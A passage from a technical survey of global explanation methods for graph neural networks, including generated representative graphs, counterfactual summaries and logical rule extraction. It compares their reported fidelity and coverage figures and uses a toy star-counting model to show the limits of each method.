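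For MUTAG, they give two oxygen atoms joined by a carbon atom as an example of a good explanation. The model classifies this fragment as mutagenic with probability 1.0, and the fragment occurs only in the mutagenic class.

With 1,000 candidates, however, adding a pattern that occurs in every graph of the other class lowers $D$ by less than 0.001, while its support can raise $S$ by several tenths. Unless $\lambda_2$ is very large, the objective will hardly penalise a pattern like the carbon ring with the nitro group. Lv and Chen set the weights by cross-validation, so how well the patterns separate the classes depends on that step.

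### Generated graphs

XGNN, published in 2020, was the first method to explain a GNN at the level of the whole model. It asks which graph the model assigns to a class most confidently:

$$\max_G\; P\big(f(G) = c\big)$$

It trains a generator by reinforcement learning to build such a graph piece by piece. After each addition, the generator gets a reward that combines the model's probability for class $c$ with terms for user-supplied rules, such as how many bonds each kind of atom can form. The rules affect only the reward, which may be why the generator could still produce oxygen atoms with six bonds.

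GNNInterpreter doesn't need such rules. Hu and Liu (2026), in *GCFX*, describe it as a numerical optimisation of a probability distribution over graphs. In symbols, it adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the distribution $P_\theta$ to solve

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{G \sim P_\theta}\big[f_c(G) + \mu \cos(z_G, \bar z_c)\big].$$

Here $f_c(G)$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $z_G$ is the model's vector for the whole graph. The second term compares $z_G$ with $\bar z_c$, its average over real graphs of the class, to keep generated graphs close to the data. During training, GNNInterpreter replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to include each edge with a smooth random approximation, much as PGExplainer does.

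If we allow nine nodes, XGNN's best "positive" star has eight blue leaves, with a sum of 8 and a probability of 0.9997. GNNInterpreter finds the same star. Its second term makes no difference here because our model represents a star by a single number, and the cosine between two positive numbers is always 1. The best "negative" star has eight red leaves.

These two pictures show that blue favours "positive" and red favours "negative", but not that the model compares the numbers of blue and red leaves. A model that ignores red leaves and requires three blue ones for "positive" would classify both stars as this model does. The two models differ on mixed stars, but the pictures show only the extremes of each class.

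GNNInterpreter's second term could add red leaves to the generated star if the model stored the two counts separately. "Positive" stars with 6 to 12 leaves have on average 5.9 blue and 3.1 red leaves, so the term would pull the generated star towards roughly two blue leaves for every red one. But the reader couldn't tell whether a red leaf is there because it supports "positive" or because real stars usually have some.

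A single representative graph is also a poor summary when several patterns lead to the same class. Hu and Liu built a data set, P5Motif, in which any one of six patterns puts a graph in the first class. A graph that maximises the score for this class might contain one or several of the six, and a reader who sees two can't tell whether the model needs both. Running the generator repeatedly may produce more of the patterns, but XGNN's objective doesn't reward variety.

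A strange generated graph can still be right about the model. If the model classifies a molecule with impossible oxygen atoms as mutagenic, that is useful to know for somebody who worries about malicious inputs. It is only weak evidence of how the model classifies ordinary molecules, because the generated one is so unlike the training data.

### Testing class-level explanations

Some self-explaining models use representative graphs in their computation. ProtGNN and PGIB each learn prototypes for every class and classify a graph by its similarity to them. Until 2025, researchers had evaluated these prototypes only as explanations of single predictions. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* tested them as explanations of classes, along with a new model, GraphOracle.

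GraphOracle first collects small subgraphs by random walks from the nodes with the most edges. It then describes each graph $G$ by its similarity to every subgraph $S_j$,

$$\psi(G, S_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G - z_{S_j} \rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right),$$

where $z$ is the vector that a GNN computes for a graph. A small network with one final weight per class and subgraph turns the similarities into a prediction. The subgraphs with the largest weights explain the class. A term in the loss encourages each subgraph to favour a single class.

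The test removes the most class-specific similarities or prototypes from this description, or keeps only those, and measures how far the predicted probability drops. These are Fid⁺ and Fid⁻ again, but they apply to the model's internal description of the graph, and the graph itself stays intact. The table gives the drops in percentage points when a quarter of the subgraphs or prototypes count as the explanation:

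| Data set | Score | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Fid⁺ | 1.4 | 0.3 | 32.4 |
| | Fid⁻ | 5.0 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Mutagenicity | Fid⁺ | 0.0 | 1.7 | 20.8 |
| | Fid⁻ | 0.1 | 14.4 | 0.0 |
| BA-2Motifs | Fid⁺ | 2.8 | −0.6 | 18.2 |
| | Fid⁻ | 13.4 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

The paper concludes that the prototypes of ProtGNN and PGIB don't faithfully explain their classes. The evidence is good for PGIB on the two molecule datasets. Its predictions barely change without the top prototypes and get much worse with only those prototypes, because PGIB also gives its classifier a subgraph of the input. On BA-2Motifs, PGIB's accuracy was only 54%, so there was hardly any correct behaviour to explain.

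ProtGNN's figures for Mutagenicity may also mean that its prototypes are interchangeable, so that any quarter of them is enough. Removing either the top prototypes or all the others changes nothing. A single blue edge of our star gets the same two scores on the label, because it is sufficient but redundant.

GraphOracle's own scores are much better, but its similarities are easy to misread. Suppose the star's vector is the hub's sum and $\theta$ is 1, as in the paper. The subgraph "two blue leaves" has a sum of 2, like our star, so their similarity is 1. A star with ten blue leaves also contains two blue leaves, but its sum is 10, so its similarity to the subgraph is practically 0. A large weight on a subgraph therefore doesn't mean that the model tests whether the graph contains that subgraph.

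The paper could not run this test on XGNN, because XGNN adds no prototypes to the model that could be removed, so it evaluated XGNN using pictures of its explanations. None showed the house or ring from BA-2Motifs or the nitro group from MUTAG, whereas GraphOracle's top subgraphs included all three. But, as with other tests against planted motifs, an explanation that lacks the expected pattern may still describe the model correctly.

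### Exemplars described in words

In large networks, exact patterns rarely repeat. Two papers in a citation network almost never have the same words and the same neighbours, and even the nodes within two steps of a paper can number in the thousands, too many to draw. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore explains node classification through exemplars, which are real nodes typical of many others, and describes them in words.

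Their method, GnnXemplar, first looks up each training node's five nearest neighbours, measured by the vectors that the GNN computes and restricted to nodes with the same predicted class. An exemplar covers all nodes that have it among their five. For a set $A$ of exemplars, the share of training nodes covered is

$$\Pi(A) = \frac{\big|\bigcup_{v \in A} \{u : v \in \text{5-NN}(u)\}\big|}{|V_{\text{train}}|}.$$

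GnnXemplar keeps adding the node that covers the most new ones until it has covered 95%. For any fixed number of exemplars, this greedy procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. A language model then writes a rule for each exemplar:

1. GnnXemplar draws 50 nodes that the exemplar covers and 50 that it doesn't.
2. It summarises each node's features and its surroundings, including the classes that the GNN predicts for nearby nodes.
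3. The language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes a short Python function that should return "true" for the covered nodes and "false" for the rest.
4. GnnXemplar runs the function and reports the nodes it got wrong, and the language model revises it. This repeats until the function is 95% accurate or after five rounds.
5. The language model translates the function into plain English.

A node fits the explanation of a class if it satisfies the rule of at least one exemplar, so the method can handle several patterns per class. A program can also compare two numbers, so such a rule could in principle express "more blue than red", which no single pattern can express.

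Armgaan and colleagues measured how often the rules matched the GNN's predictions on test nodes. This is the agreement defined above, except that a program applies the rules instead of a reader. Agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 on eight data sets. GNNInterpreter reached 0.47 to 0.50 on the three data sets where they could apply it. The reported precision and recall imply that about half of the test nodes belonged to the class in question, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

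That comparison puts GNNInterpreter at a disadvantage because its developers designed it to generate typical graphs, not rules. Armgaan and colleagues turned its graphs into a rule by requiring an exact match with a node's surroundings. On two data sets, this rule had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, the same scores it would have if it accepted every node.

On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, and ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network, GnnXemplar's own rules were almost always right when they assigned a node to a class (precision 0.98 and 0.99). But they found only 58% and 67% of the nodes that the GNN assigned to a given class, so the GNN's predictions for the rest must depend on something the rules don't capture.

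The rules also depend on the GNN's own predictions for neighbouring nodes. The rule for papers on "Rule Learning", for example, accepts papers whose neighbours the GNN mostly classifies as Rule Learning. A reader can apply this rule only after running the GNN on the neighbours. The predicted class of a neighbour isn't an input to the GNN, so it can't cause the prediction. Linked nodes often get the same class because they receive many of the same messages, and a rule can rely on this agreement without identifying the features that produced it.

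In one case, the rules still revealed a fault in a model. The task was to predict which users of a question-and-answer site would stay active, using a network of those users. Inactive users are mostly linked to active ones, but according to GnnXemplar's rule they are linked to other inactive users. The researchers looked at the GNN's predictions and found that it had wrongly labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too. The rule therefore matched the model's predictions rather than the true labels. The model's precision for this class was only 0.68.

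Armgaan and colleagues also asked 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering to compare explanations in words with drawings of subgraphs. Each person saw five pairs and chose the version they found more helpful in each. They chose the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons. The researchers had removed all node features from the text so that it had no more content than the drawing. The preference for text was weakest, and not statistically significant, for the pair with a small, simple drawing. The researchers told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. The study is good evidence of what people prefer, but it didn't test whether either version helps them predict the model's output. To test that, researchers could show participants an explanation and ask them to classify new nodes as the model would.

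### Counterfactual summaries

Counterfactuals can also describe a whole class. GCFExplainer, which Huang and colleagues published in 2023, looks for a few graphs that serve as counterfactuals for many inputs at once. For a set $\Omega$ of such graphs and the set $D_c$ of inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, the two main measures are

$$\text{Coverage}_\delta(\Omega) = \frac{\big|\{G \in D_c : \min_{G^* \in \Omega} d(G, G^*) \leq \delta\}\big|}{|D_c|}, \qquad \text{Cost}(\Omega) = \underset{G \in D_c}{\text{mean}}\; \min_{G^* \in \Omega} d(G, G^*).$$

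The distance $d$ is the number of edits that turn one graph into the other, and $\delta$ is the largest distance at which a counterfactual counts. Coverage is the share of inputs with a counterfactual within distance $\delta$, and cost is the average distance from an input to its nearest counterfactual. Some papers use the median distance instead.

GCFExplainer considers all graphs near the inputs and links any two that differ by a single edit. It walks along these links at random, favoring graphs it has already visited, and collects counterfactuals on the way. It then builds a small summary greedily, each time adding the counterfactual that covers the most new inputs.

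The star example is a favorable case for this approach. The inputs are again the "positive" stars with 6 to 12 leaves, and one edit adds, deletes or repaints a leaf. If $\delta$ is 1, the greedy procedure first picks the star with four blue and four red leaves, then the one with five of each, and then the stars with three of each and six of each. These four stars cover 54% of the inputs. All four are ties that the model labels "negative", and adding one blue leaf to any of them makes it "positive". A reader who sees this at four sizes can probably guess the rule, but would not have guessed it from the star with eight blue leaves.

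Realistic graphs are harder to find by search. Hu and Liu show that GCFExplainer's edits can give fluorine four bonds and carbon six. Their method, GCFX, learns to generate counterfactuals. Two encoders read the same graph, one with its actual label and the other with the opposite label. GCFX then replaces each node's state with the closest of 1,024 learned vectors, which represent typical local structures, and a decoder builds a graph from these vectors. Training pushes the graph decoded from the first encoder's output to match the input, and the graph from the second to be similar to the input but classified differently by the model. A greedy procedure again chooses which counterfactuals go into the summary.

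In the paper's tests, each summary contained 50 graphs for the three molecule datasets and 20 for P5Motif. BBBP classifies molecules by whether they can pass from the blood to the brain.

| Data set | Coverage, GCFExplainer | Coverage, GCFX | Cost, GCFExplainer | Cost, GCFX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5Motif | 33.2% | 41.3% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Mutagenicity | 53.3% | 59.8% | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| AIDS | 27.3% | 31.9% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
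| BBBP | 28.8% | 29.9% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

GCFX covers more inputs on every data set, but its counterfactuals for molecules are on average further from the inputs. Even with 50 graphs, both methods leave between 40% and 73% of the molecules without a close enough counterfactual. Someone comparing 50 molecules with their originals may also not find a rule.

The coverage formula measures only distance, so it is meaningful only if every graph in the summary changes the prediction. Hu and Liu check this with a ratio of the model's probabilities for the two classes, capped at 1.5 and averaged over the summary. GCFX's averages lie between 1.15 and 1.31. An average of 1.3 could come from a summary in which a fifth of the graphs have a ratio of 0.5 and so don't change the prediction.

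Even when all the counterfactuals are valid, coverage measures how many inputs they reach, not why the prediction changes. Suppose the inputs are stars with eight blue or red leaves, more of them blue, and one green leaf. The counting model and the model that outputs "positive" if there is a green leaf both label these stars "positive". Both models label a star with four blue leaves, four red leaves and no green leaf "negative", so it is a valid counterfactual for both, with the same coverage and cost. Compared with our star with five blue leaves, three red leaves and a green leaf, it lacks the green leaf and has as many red leaves as blue ones. The green-leaf model responds only to the first change, and the counting model only to the second.

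### Edits learned with the model

Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, build the search for global counterfactuals into the training of the GNN. Their model, GCSGNN, represents a graph by a vector $h_G$ and learns a few edits that it can apply to any graph. Each edit overwrites certain entries of the vector with fixed values:

$$\hat h_G = (I - MM^\top)\,h_G + M s$$

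The matrix $M$ selects the entries, $s$ holds the new values, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term clears the selected entries and the second fills them in. A decoder turns the new vector back into a graph, and the complete model classifies this graph to check that the prediction has changed. The loss rewards correct predictions, accurate decoding and edits that change the prediction.

Here coverage is the share of graphs for which at least one edit works, with no limit on distance. The distance in the table adds up the squared differences in node features, edge features and links, and BZR_MD is another set of molecules:

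| Data set | Coverage, GCFExplainer | Coverage, GCSGNN | Distance, GCFExplainer | Distance, GCSGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 2.8% | 80.3% | 8.1 | 16.3 |
| BZR_MD | 10.6% | 93.7% | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| MUTAG | 34.5% | 99.8% | 8.8 | 14.2 |

Coverage figures from different papers aren't comparable, since GCFExplainer covers 27.3% of the AIDS dataset in Hu and Liu's tests but 2.8% here. The edits are also large. Replacing one atom with another adds 2 to the distance, so a distance of 14.2 is equivalent to replacing about seven atoms in a molecule of about 18.

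If distance isn't limited, an edit can have perfect coverage without explaining anything. Our model represents a star by its sum, so the edit "set the sum to −1" makes every star "negative". The decoder could draw the same star, with three blue and four red leaves, each time. Coverage would be 100%, but the edit wouldn't show how the leaves produce the sum.

High coverage may also be a result of how the model was trained. When the researchers trained the classifier first and the edits afterwards, coverage fell more than in any of their other variants. They see this as a benefit of training everything together. But joint training also favors a model whose predictions are easy to flip with these particular edits, so we may learn little from the result about a GNN trained only to make predictions.

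GCSGNN's pictures are easier to interpret than its numbers. It learned three edits that change a "0" into a "1" in graphs made from images of handwritten digits. The edit for wide zeros adds a vertical stroke in the middle and weakens the loop. The edit for medium zeros suppresses more of the loop, and the one for narrow zeros removes it almost completely. A reader might conclude that the model recognises a "1" by its vertical stroke.

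Zheng and colleagues also applied an adapted GNNExplainer to the same trained model. It changed the prediction for 98.5% of the zeros by altering scattered pixels that look like neither digit. They consider this a weakness of GNNExplainer, whose edits were more than twice as large as GCSGNN's. But the scattered pixels did change the model's output, so the model can predict "1" without a vertical stroke, and GCSGNN's explanations leave out some of what affects the model's predictions.

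## Global explanations by rules and formulas

A logical rule can express a condition such as "a house or a wheel, but not both", which a picture of a typical graph can't. If the rule is accurate enough, one can also use it to predict the output for a new graph without running the model, by checking which motifs the graph contains and applying the rule.

Rule fidelity is the share of unseen graphs on which the rule gives the same label as the model. It is the same as the agreement defined for representative graphs, except that a program assigns the labels instead of a reader. Unlike Fid⁺ and Fid⁻, it doesn't involve deleting parts of the graph. Because it compares the rule's labels with the model's rather than with the true labels, a rule that repeats the model's mistakes scores higher than one that corrects them.

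### Rules from clustered masks

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, introduced GLGExplainer, which builds a formula out of instance-level explanations:

1. PGExplainer produces a mask for every graph. Cutting the mask at a threshold leaves one or more connected pieces.
2. A small GNN turns each piece into a vector, and GLGExplainer assigns the piece to the nearest of a few learned prototypes. The pieces that share a prototype form a concept.
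3. For each graph, GLGExplainer records which concepts occur at least once.
4. A logic network, a neural network from which one can read off a Boolean formula, learns to reproduce the GNN's predictions from these records.

The main test used BAMultiShapes, a set of 1,000 random graphs with planted houses, grids and wheels. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three motifs, and to class 0 otherwise. GLGExplainer's formula put graphs with all three motifs in class 1. Their correct class is 0, but the GNN misclassified every such graph in the same way, which is good evidence that the formula described the GNN and not just the labels.

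Azzolin and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.96 on BAMultiShapes and 0.81 on Mutagenicity. The formula for Mutagenicity has only two concepts and amounts to "mutagenic if there is a nitro group". But they chose the threshold for these masks by how well the masks matched the known motifs, so the nitro group appears partly because of that choice.

The formula can contain only what the masks contain, so if the masks leave out the red edges of "positive" stars, no later step can restore them. Poor masks can lower the fidelity, as Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge, but on the star they can also raise it. PGExplainer's generator has access to the hub's sum, so it can keep blue edges when the output is "positive" and red ones when it is "negative". The formula "positive if the mask contains a blue piece" then agrees with the model on every star. The same rule applied to the whole star instead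 of its mask would agree with the model on only 43% of stars with 6 to 12 leaves, because nearly every star has a blue leaf.

### Rules from computation trees

*GRAPHTRAIL*, by Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, introduces a method that starts from computation trees and doesn't need masks. A node's tree has the node at the root, its neighbours on the next level, their neighbours on the level after that, and so on for as many levels as the GNN has rounds of message passing. The tree determines the node's final state. A graph has only one tree per node, whereas the number of its subgraphs can grow exponentially with its size, so there are far fewer trees than subgraphs to search.

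GraphTrail ranks the trees by their Shapley values. It values a set of trees by combining the final states of only the nodes whose trees are in the set, then measuring how well the model predicts the true labels from them. Like Gem's edge scores, this ranking favours trees that improve the model's accuracy, so a tree that causes wrong predictions may rank too low to appear in the formula.

Symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits given data, then combines the top trees using AND, OR, NOT and XOR. For each class, it minimises

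$$\text{disagreements with the GNN} + \alpha \times \text{length of the formula}.$$

GraphTrail reached a fidelity of 0.87 on BAMultiShapes and 0.72 on Mutagenicity. When Armgaan and colleagues reran GLGExplainer, it scored 0.48 and 0.62, well below its published results. They attribute the discrepancy partly to leaked test data in the original Mutagenicity experiments. GLGExplainer's fidelity also depends heavily on the GNN architecture, reaching 0.93 on BAMultiShapes with a GAT instead of a GIN.

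GLGExplainer's formulas were also tested as a user would see them, with each concept replaced by one typical subgraph. The test checked whether a graph contained that subgraph. Fidelity fell from 0.48 to 0 on BAMultiShapes and from 0.62 to 0.53 on Mutagenicity. The subgraphs in a cluster varied too much in structure for any one to represent the rest.

### Names for single units

In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues try to name what each neuron in the model detects. A neuron has a value at every node, and their method searches for the description that best matches the nodes where this value is high. It builds descriptions from simple properties, such as "is a nitrogen atom" or "has at most five neighbours", joined by AND, OR and NOT. A description's score depends on the overlap between the nodes it fits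 and the nodes where the neuron's value is high, and a perfect match scores 1.

In a GIN trained on MUTAG, one unit matched the nitro group with a score of 0.93, and at least two others detected nearly the same pattern. In a model that classified networks of film actors by genre, one unit responded to actors with at most seven links and favoured "action", while another responded to actors with at most five and favoured "romance".

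These descriptions are easier to check than a generated graph, but they are least precise for the units that most influence the output, which typically scored only about 0.5 on MUTAG and a set of Reddit discussions. Longer training also made units harder to describe, sometimes without improving test accuracy.

The result depends on which properties the researchers supply. The hub's unit in the star is above 0 when the hub has more blue neighbours than red. A search that includes this property finds a perfect match, but a search limited to "is next to a blue node" doesn't. Naming the units is also not enough to give a rule for a class, because the rule depends on how the model combines them.

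### Rules from hidden activations

*LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds such rules from the model's internal values. It first fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to the GNN's final vectors for whole graphs, which identifies a few informative entries of the vector and a threshold for each. It then describes each node by the shape of its surroundings and whether those entries in its own vector exceed their thresholds. Each distinct combination is a predicate, which holds for a graph if at least one node fits it. A second decision tree predicts the GNN's output from the predicates, and its branches are the rules.

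A predicate such as "this shape, with entry 1 above 0.18" means little to a chemist. LogicXGNN therefore fits further trees that predict, from the input features, which nodes fit the predicate. Geng and colleagues work through an example with five graphs and a one-layer GNN that classifies them all correctly. The method finds six predicates but needs only one of them, which describes a node with two edges. The complete rule is

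$$\exists v:\ \text{degree}(v) = 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class } 1, \qquad \forall v:\ \text{degree}(v) \neq 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class } 0.$$

In words, the model outputs class 1 if some node has exactly two edges, and class 0 otherwise. Anyone can apply this rule without running the GNN, but five graphs are far too few to show that the model follows it on other graphs. Rules for real molecules are longer, and most refer to particular subgraphs or combinations of features.

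### Reconstructing the model's scores

A rule that matches the label may not show how close the model was to another answer. In *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025) present TreeX, which tries to reproduce the raw score the model gives each class before converting the scores to probabilities.

TreeX clusters node states to find concepts and learns rules about which concepts are present or absent. Each rule has a learned weight and a vector computed from the vectors of its concepts. For a new graph, TreeX replaces only the GNN's readout, adding up the weighted vectors of the rules that apply and feeding the total into the GNN's unchanged last stage. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared difference between the resulting scores and the GNN's original scores.

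Lu and colleagues measured how much the two sets of probabilities overlap, where 100% means they are identical. The average overlap was 97.2% on BA-2Motifs, 79.3% on Mutagenicity and 75.5% on NCI1, another set of molecules. A version that weighted the concepts directly, without rules, reached 63.8% on NCI1. The rules therefore increased the overlap on NCI1, but they leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

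TreeX can also show how much each rule contributes by removing it and recomputing the scores. On average, removing the most important rule for a graph lowered the score of the predicted class and raised the others. But this intervention changes TreeX, not the GNN, so it shows only that the reconstruction depends on the rule. The GNN may compute the same scores in another way.

### Comparing the fidelity figures

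Geng and colleagues argue that fidelity should refer to the subgraphs and conditions that the user finally receives. In their test, a method gets credit for a graph only if exactly one class's rule applies and the GNN predicts that class. They weight the result by class, so always naming the same one of two classes should give 50%. Lu and colleagues took over their figures for the other methods and added TreeX:

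| Method | BAMultiShapes | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | 31.1% | 39.0% | 9.6% |
| GraphTrail | 79.8% | 65.9% | 60.0% |
| LogicXGNN | 82.7% | 81.4% | 73.8% |
| TreeX | 89.0% | 80.4% | 74.2% |

GLGExplainer can score below 50% because its rules for different classes often apply to the same graph, which counts as an error. On BBBP, GraphTrail scored 50.0% in every run. It gave a rule for only one class, and the rule's motifs were chemically impossible, so no molecule matched them and all molecules were assigned to the other class.

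The differences between LogicXGNN and TreeX on the molecule datasets are too small to rank them. TreeX's result on Mutagenicity varied by 8.4 points between runs, and the GNNs being explained may also have differed, since Lu and colleagues didn't rerun the other methods. The difference in speed is clearer. On Mutagenicity, GraphTrail took about five and a half hours, LogicXGNN ten minutes and TreeX half a minute.

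Claims about the quality of the subgraphs are less consistent. Armgaan and colleagues report that GraphTrail's formula for Mutagenicity included six of eight chemical groups known to cause mutations. Geng and colleagues write that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs for this data set was chemically valid, but their own table lists 61.9% of them as valid.

### Rules from provably sufficient sets

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) presents AXSGC, a method that starts from provably correct explanations. It works on Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), a GNN without the nonlinear steps between rounds of message passing. An SGC's score for each class is a weighted sum of the features of all nearby nodes, so one can calculate the worst case exactly.

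Suppose that features are either present or absent, as with the words in a paper. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which a present feature $i$ favours the predicted class over a rival. If we fix a set $S$ of present features and allow any of the others to disappear, the predicted class's smallest possible lead is

$$\text{margin}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \min(0, \delta_i).$$

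In the worst case, every helpful feature outside $S$ disappears and every harmful one stays. AXSGC starts with all present features and drops them one by one, as long as the margin stays at or above zero for every rival class. For the star, the prime-implicant explanation of four blue leaves has a margin of 4 − 3 = 1. The paper's condition would also accept three blue leaves, but their margin of 0 is a tie, which our model labels "negative". The guarantee covers only features that disappear. If the fifth blue leaf turned red, the other four would no longer be enough.

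To get global rules, AXSGC replaces each feature in these sets with a general statement, such as "this word appears in the explanation through a paper two links away". A decision tree then predicts the SGC's output from the statements. With the same limit on tree depth for both methods, the results were:

| Data set | Fidelity, AXSGC | Rules, AXSGC | Fidelity, LogicXGNN | Rules, LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
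| BA-Shapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The last three are citation networks. The PubMed result needs checking, because the SGC's own accuracy there was also 99.9%, compared with 74.4% on Cora and 61.7% on Citeseer, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

As Cavalcante and Rocha point out, the proof applies to the sufficient sets but not to the global rules. The rules also refer to a node's explanation rather than directly to its surroundings. To apply one to a new paper, a user must run the SGC, compute a sufficient set for the class it predicts, and check what the set contains. That set can reveal the predicted class, as GLGExplainer's masks can. On the star, sufficient sets for "positive" contain only blue leaves and those for "negative" only red ones, so the rule "positive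 if the explanation contains a blue leaf" has perfect fidelity but doesn't show that the model counts leaves.

### The counting limit

No finite rule about which motifs are present or absent, however long, can express "blue outnumbers red" for stars of every size. Let $k$ be the largest number of leaves of one colour in any motif the rule uses. All stars with at least $k$ blue and $k$ red leaves contain the same motifs from the rule. The rule therefore gives the same answer for $k+1$ blue and $k$ red leaves as for $k$ blue and $k+1$ red ones, although the model gives opposite answers.

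For a limited range of sizes, a short rule is enough. On stars with 6 to 12 leaves, the following rule always agrees with the model. It outputs "positive" if any of these conditions holds:

- there are at least four blue leaves and fewer than four red ones;
- there are at least five blue leaves and fewer than five red ones;
- there are at least six blue leaves and fewer than six red ones.

The rule first fails at 13 leaves, where it labels a star with seven blue and six red leaves "negative". If each leaf's colour is chosen by a fair coin flip, the model labels 41% of stars with 20 leaves "positive", but the rule labels only 2% that way. A test set of stars with 6 to 12 leaves would not reveal this failure.

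Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that neither GraphTrail nor GLGExplainer can express how often a concept occurs. GraphTrail counts the occurrences of each tree, but its formulas use only Boolean operators because Armgaan and colleagues consider adding trees meaningless. Adding or subtracting the trees' counts can still be meaningful. For example, if the star's readout added up the leaves directly, the exact rule would be "blue count minus red count is above 0". In our version, the readout takes only the hub, so GraphTrail would have to list the hub's possible trees. Stars with 6 to 12 leaves have 70 such trees, 33 of them with a blue majority.

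LogicXGNN comes closer, because it records how often each feature occurs among nodes in equivalent positions, such as the leaves of a star. Its trees could learn that more than half of the leaves must be blue. But stars with eight and nine leaves have different shapes, so LogicXGNN would have to learn the comparison separately for each size, and it would have no predicate for a star with 13 leaves. GnnXemplar's rules are short programs, so they could compare two counts at any size.

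### Rules with a guarantee

High fidelity on a test set doesn't guarantee that a rule holds for other graphs. For some GNNs, researchers can prove that it does. They write the rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones:

$$B_1 \wedge \dots \wedge B_n \rightarrow H$$

If all the conditions $B_1$ to $B_n$ hold, the rule adds the fact $H$. A rule is sound for a GNN if, on every data set, the GNN derives every fact that the rule derives. A set of rules is equivalent to the GNN if the two derive the same facts on every data set.

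Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, prove that an equivalent set of rules exists for every monotonic max-sum GNN, and that a program can compute it from the GNN. These GNNs aggregate by a maximum or a sum, and none of the weights that multiply node states is negative. Adding facts to the input can therefore never remove a fact from the output. A node may have any number of neighbours, but once enough of them have pushed a value over its threshold, the rest can't change the result, so rules of limited length are enough. For example, a model that outputs "positive" for at least two blue leaves is equivalent to

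$$E(h,x) \wedge E(h,y) \wedge \text{Blue}(x) \wedge \text{Blue}(y) \wedge x \neq y \rightarrow \text{Positive}(h),$$

where $E(h,x)$ means that $h$ and $x$ share an edge. Tena Cucala and colleagues describe the result as a starting point for practical methods of extraction.

Our counting model isn't monotonic, because a red leaf counts −1. It also has no sound rule for "positive", because any rule that derives "positive" for a star still does so after we add enough red leaves to make the star "negative".

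Ordinary trained GNNs can have the same problem. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) reports that models trained without restrictions did not learn sound rules, even on data generated by monotonic rules. Clamping the weights during training increased the number of sound rules but made the models less accurate.

Later work extends the guarantees to other architectures. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) gives a way to check rules for models that predict missing links, provided the function that scores a link never decreases when its inputs increase. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) covers a restricted kind of GNN that averages its messages. On one data set, the paper found an average of 29 sound rules with no conditions, which means that the model derives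 the same kind of fact about everything. The paper calls these rules absurd but notes that the model had learned them. They are provably sound, so they are not errors introduced by the explanation method.

### Formulas for physical laws

Symbolic regression can do more if it can use arithmetic and has access to the individual parts of a GNN. In 2020, Miles Cranmer, who wrote the symbolic regression program that GraphTrail uses, and his colleagues trained GNNs to predict how particles move under forces such as gravity. A penalty encouraged each message to use only a few numbers, which turned out to be close to linear combinations of the true forces. Symbolic regression on the messages then recovered the force laws. For simulated dark matter, the extracted formula generalised better to unfamiliar data than the GNN did.

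In the star, the same procedure would fit one formula to the messages (+1 for blue, −1 for red) and another to the output ("positive" if the sum is above 0). The explanation keeps the GNN's own summation between the two, so the formula for the whole graph doesn't have to count leaves, and the result holds for any number of them.

This works best if each message depends on a few meaningful quantities, such as distance and mass. Messages in a GNN for molecules may have dozens of entries that mix many chemical properties over several rounds, and they may have no short formula.

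### Same predictions, different computation

The main objection to rule fidelity is that a rule and a model can agree on every test input and still compute their answers differently. The rule with three conditions agrees with the counting model on all stars with 6 to 12 leaves, although it never compares the two totals. Testing on larger stars would reveal the difference, but testing on more stars of these sizes wouldn't.

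Sometimes no input can reveal how a model computes its labels. A model whose hub takes the mean of its messages labels every star the same way as one whose hub takes the sum, but the two behave differently when they are modified. Suppose blue leaves send +1, other leaves send −1, and an engineer raises the threshold for "positive" from 0 to 1 to make the model more cautious. The model that uses the sum will then require at least two more blue leaves than other leaves. The model that uses the mean will never output "positive", since a mean of +1s and −1s can't exceed 1. The engineer couldn't use a rule with perfect fidelity to predict which of these would happen.

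Armgaan and colleagues describe a similar problem with their own formulas. Different subgraphs can produce the same computation trees, so swapping one such subgraph for another in a formula doesn't change its fidelity. Their method shows the most common subgraph for each tree, but fidelity is no reason to prefer that one.

One reply is that users often need only to predict the model's output. A chemist who screens molecules wants to know which kinds the model will reject, and doesn't need to know whether it adds or averages. Xuanyuan and colleagues similarly call a concept interpretable if a person can accurately predict where it applies from its description alone. A rule can also reveal faults without describing the computation, as GLGExplainer's formula did for graphs with three motifs.

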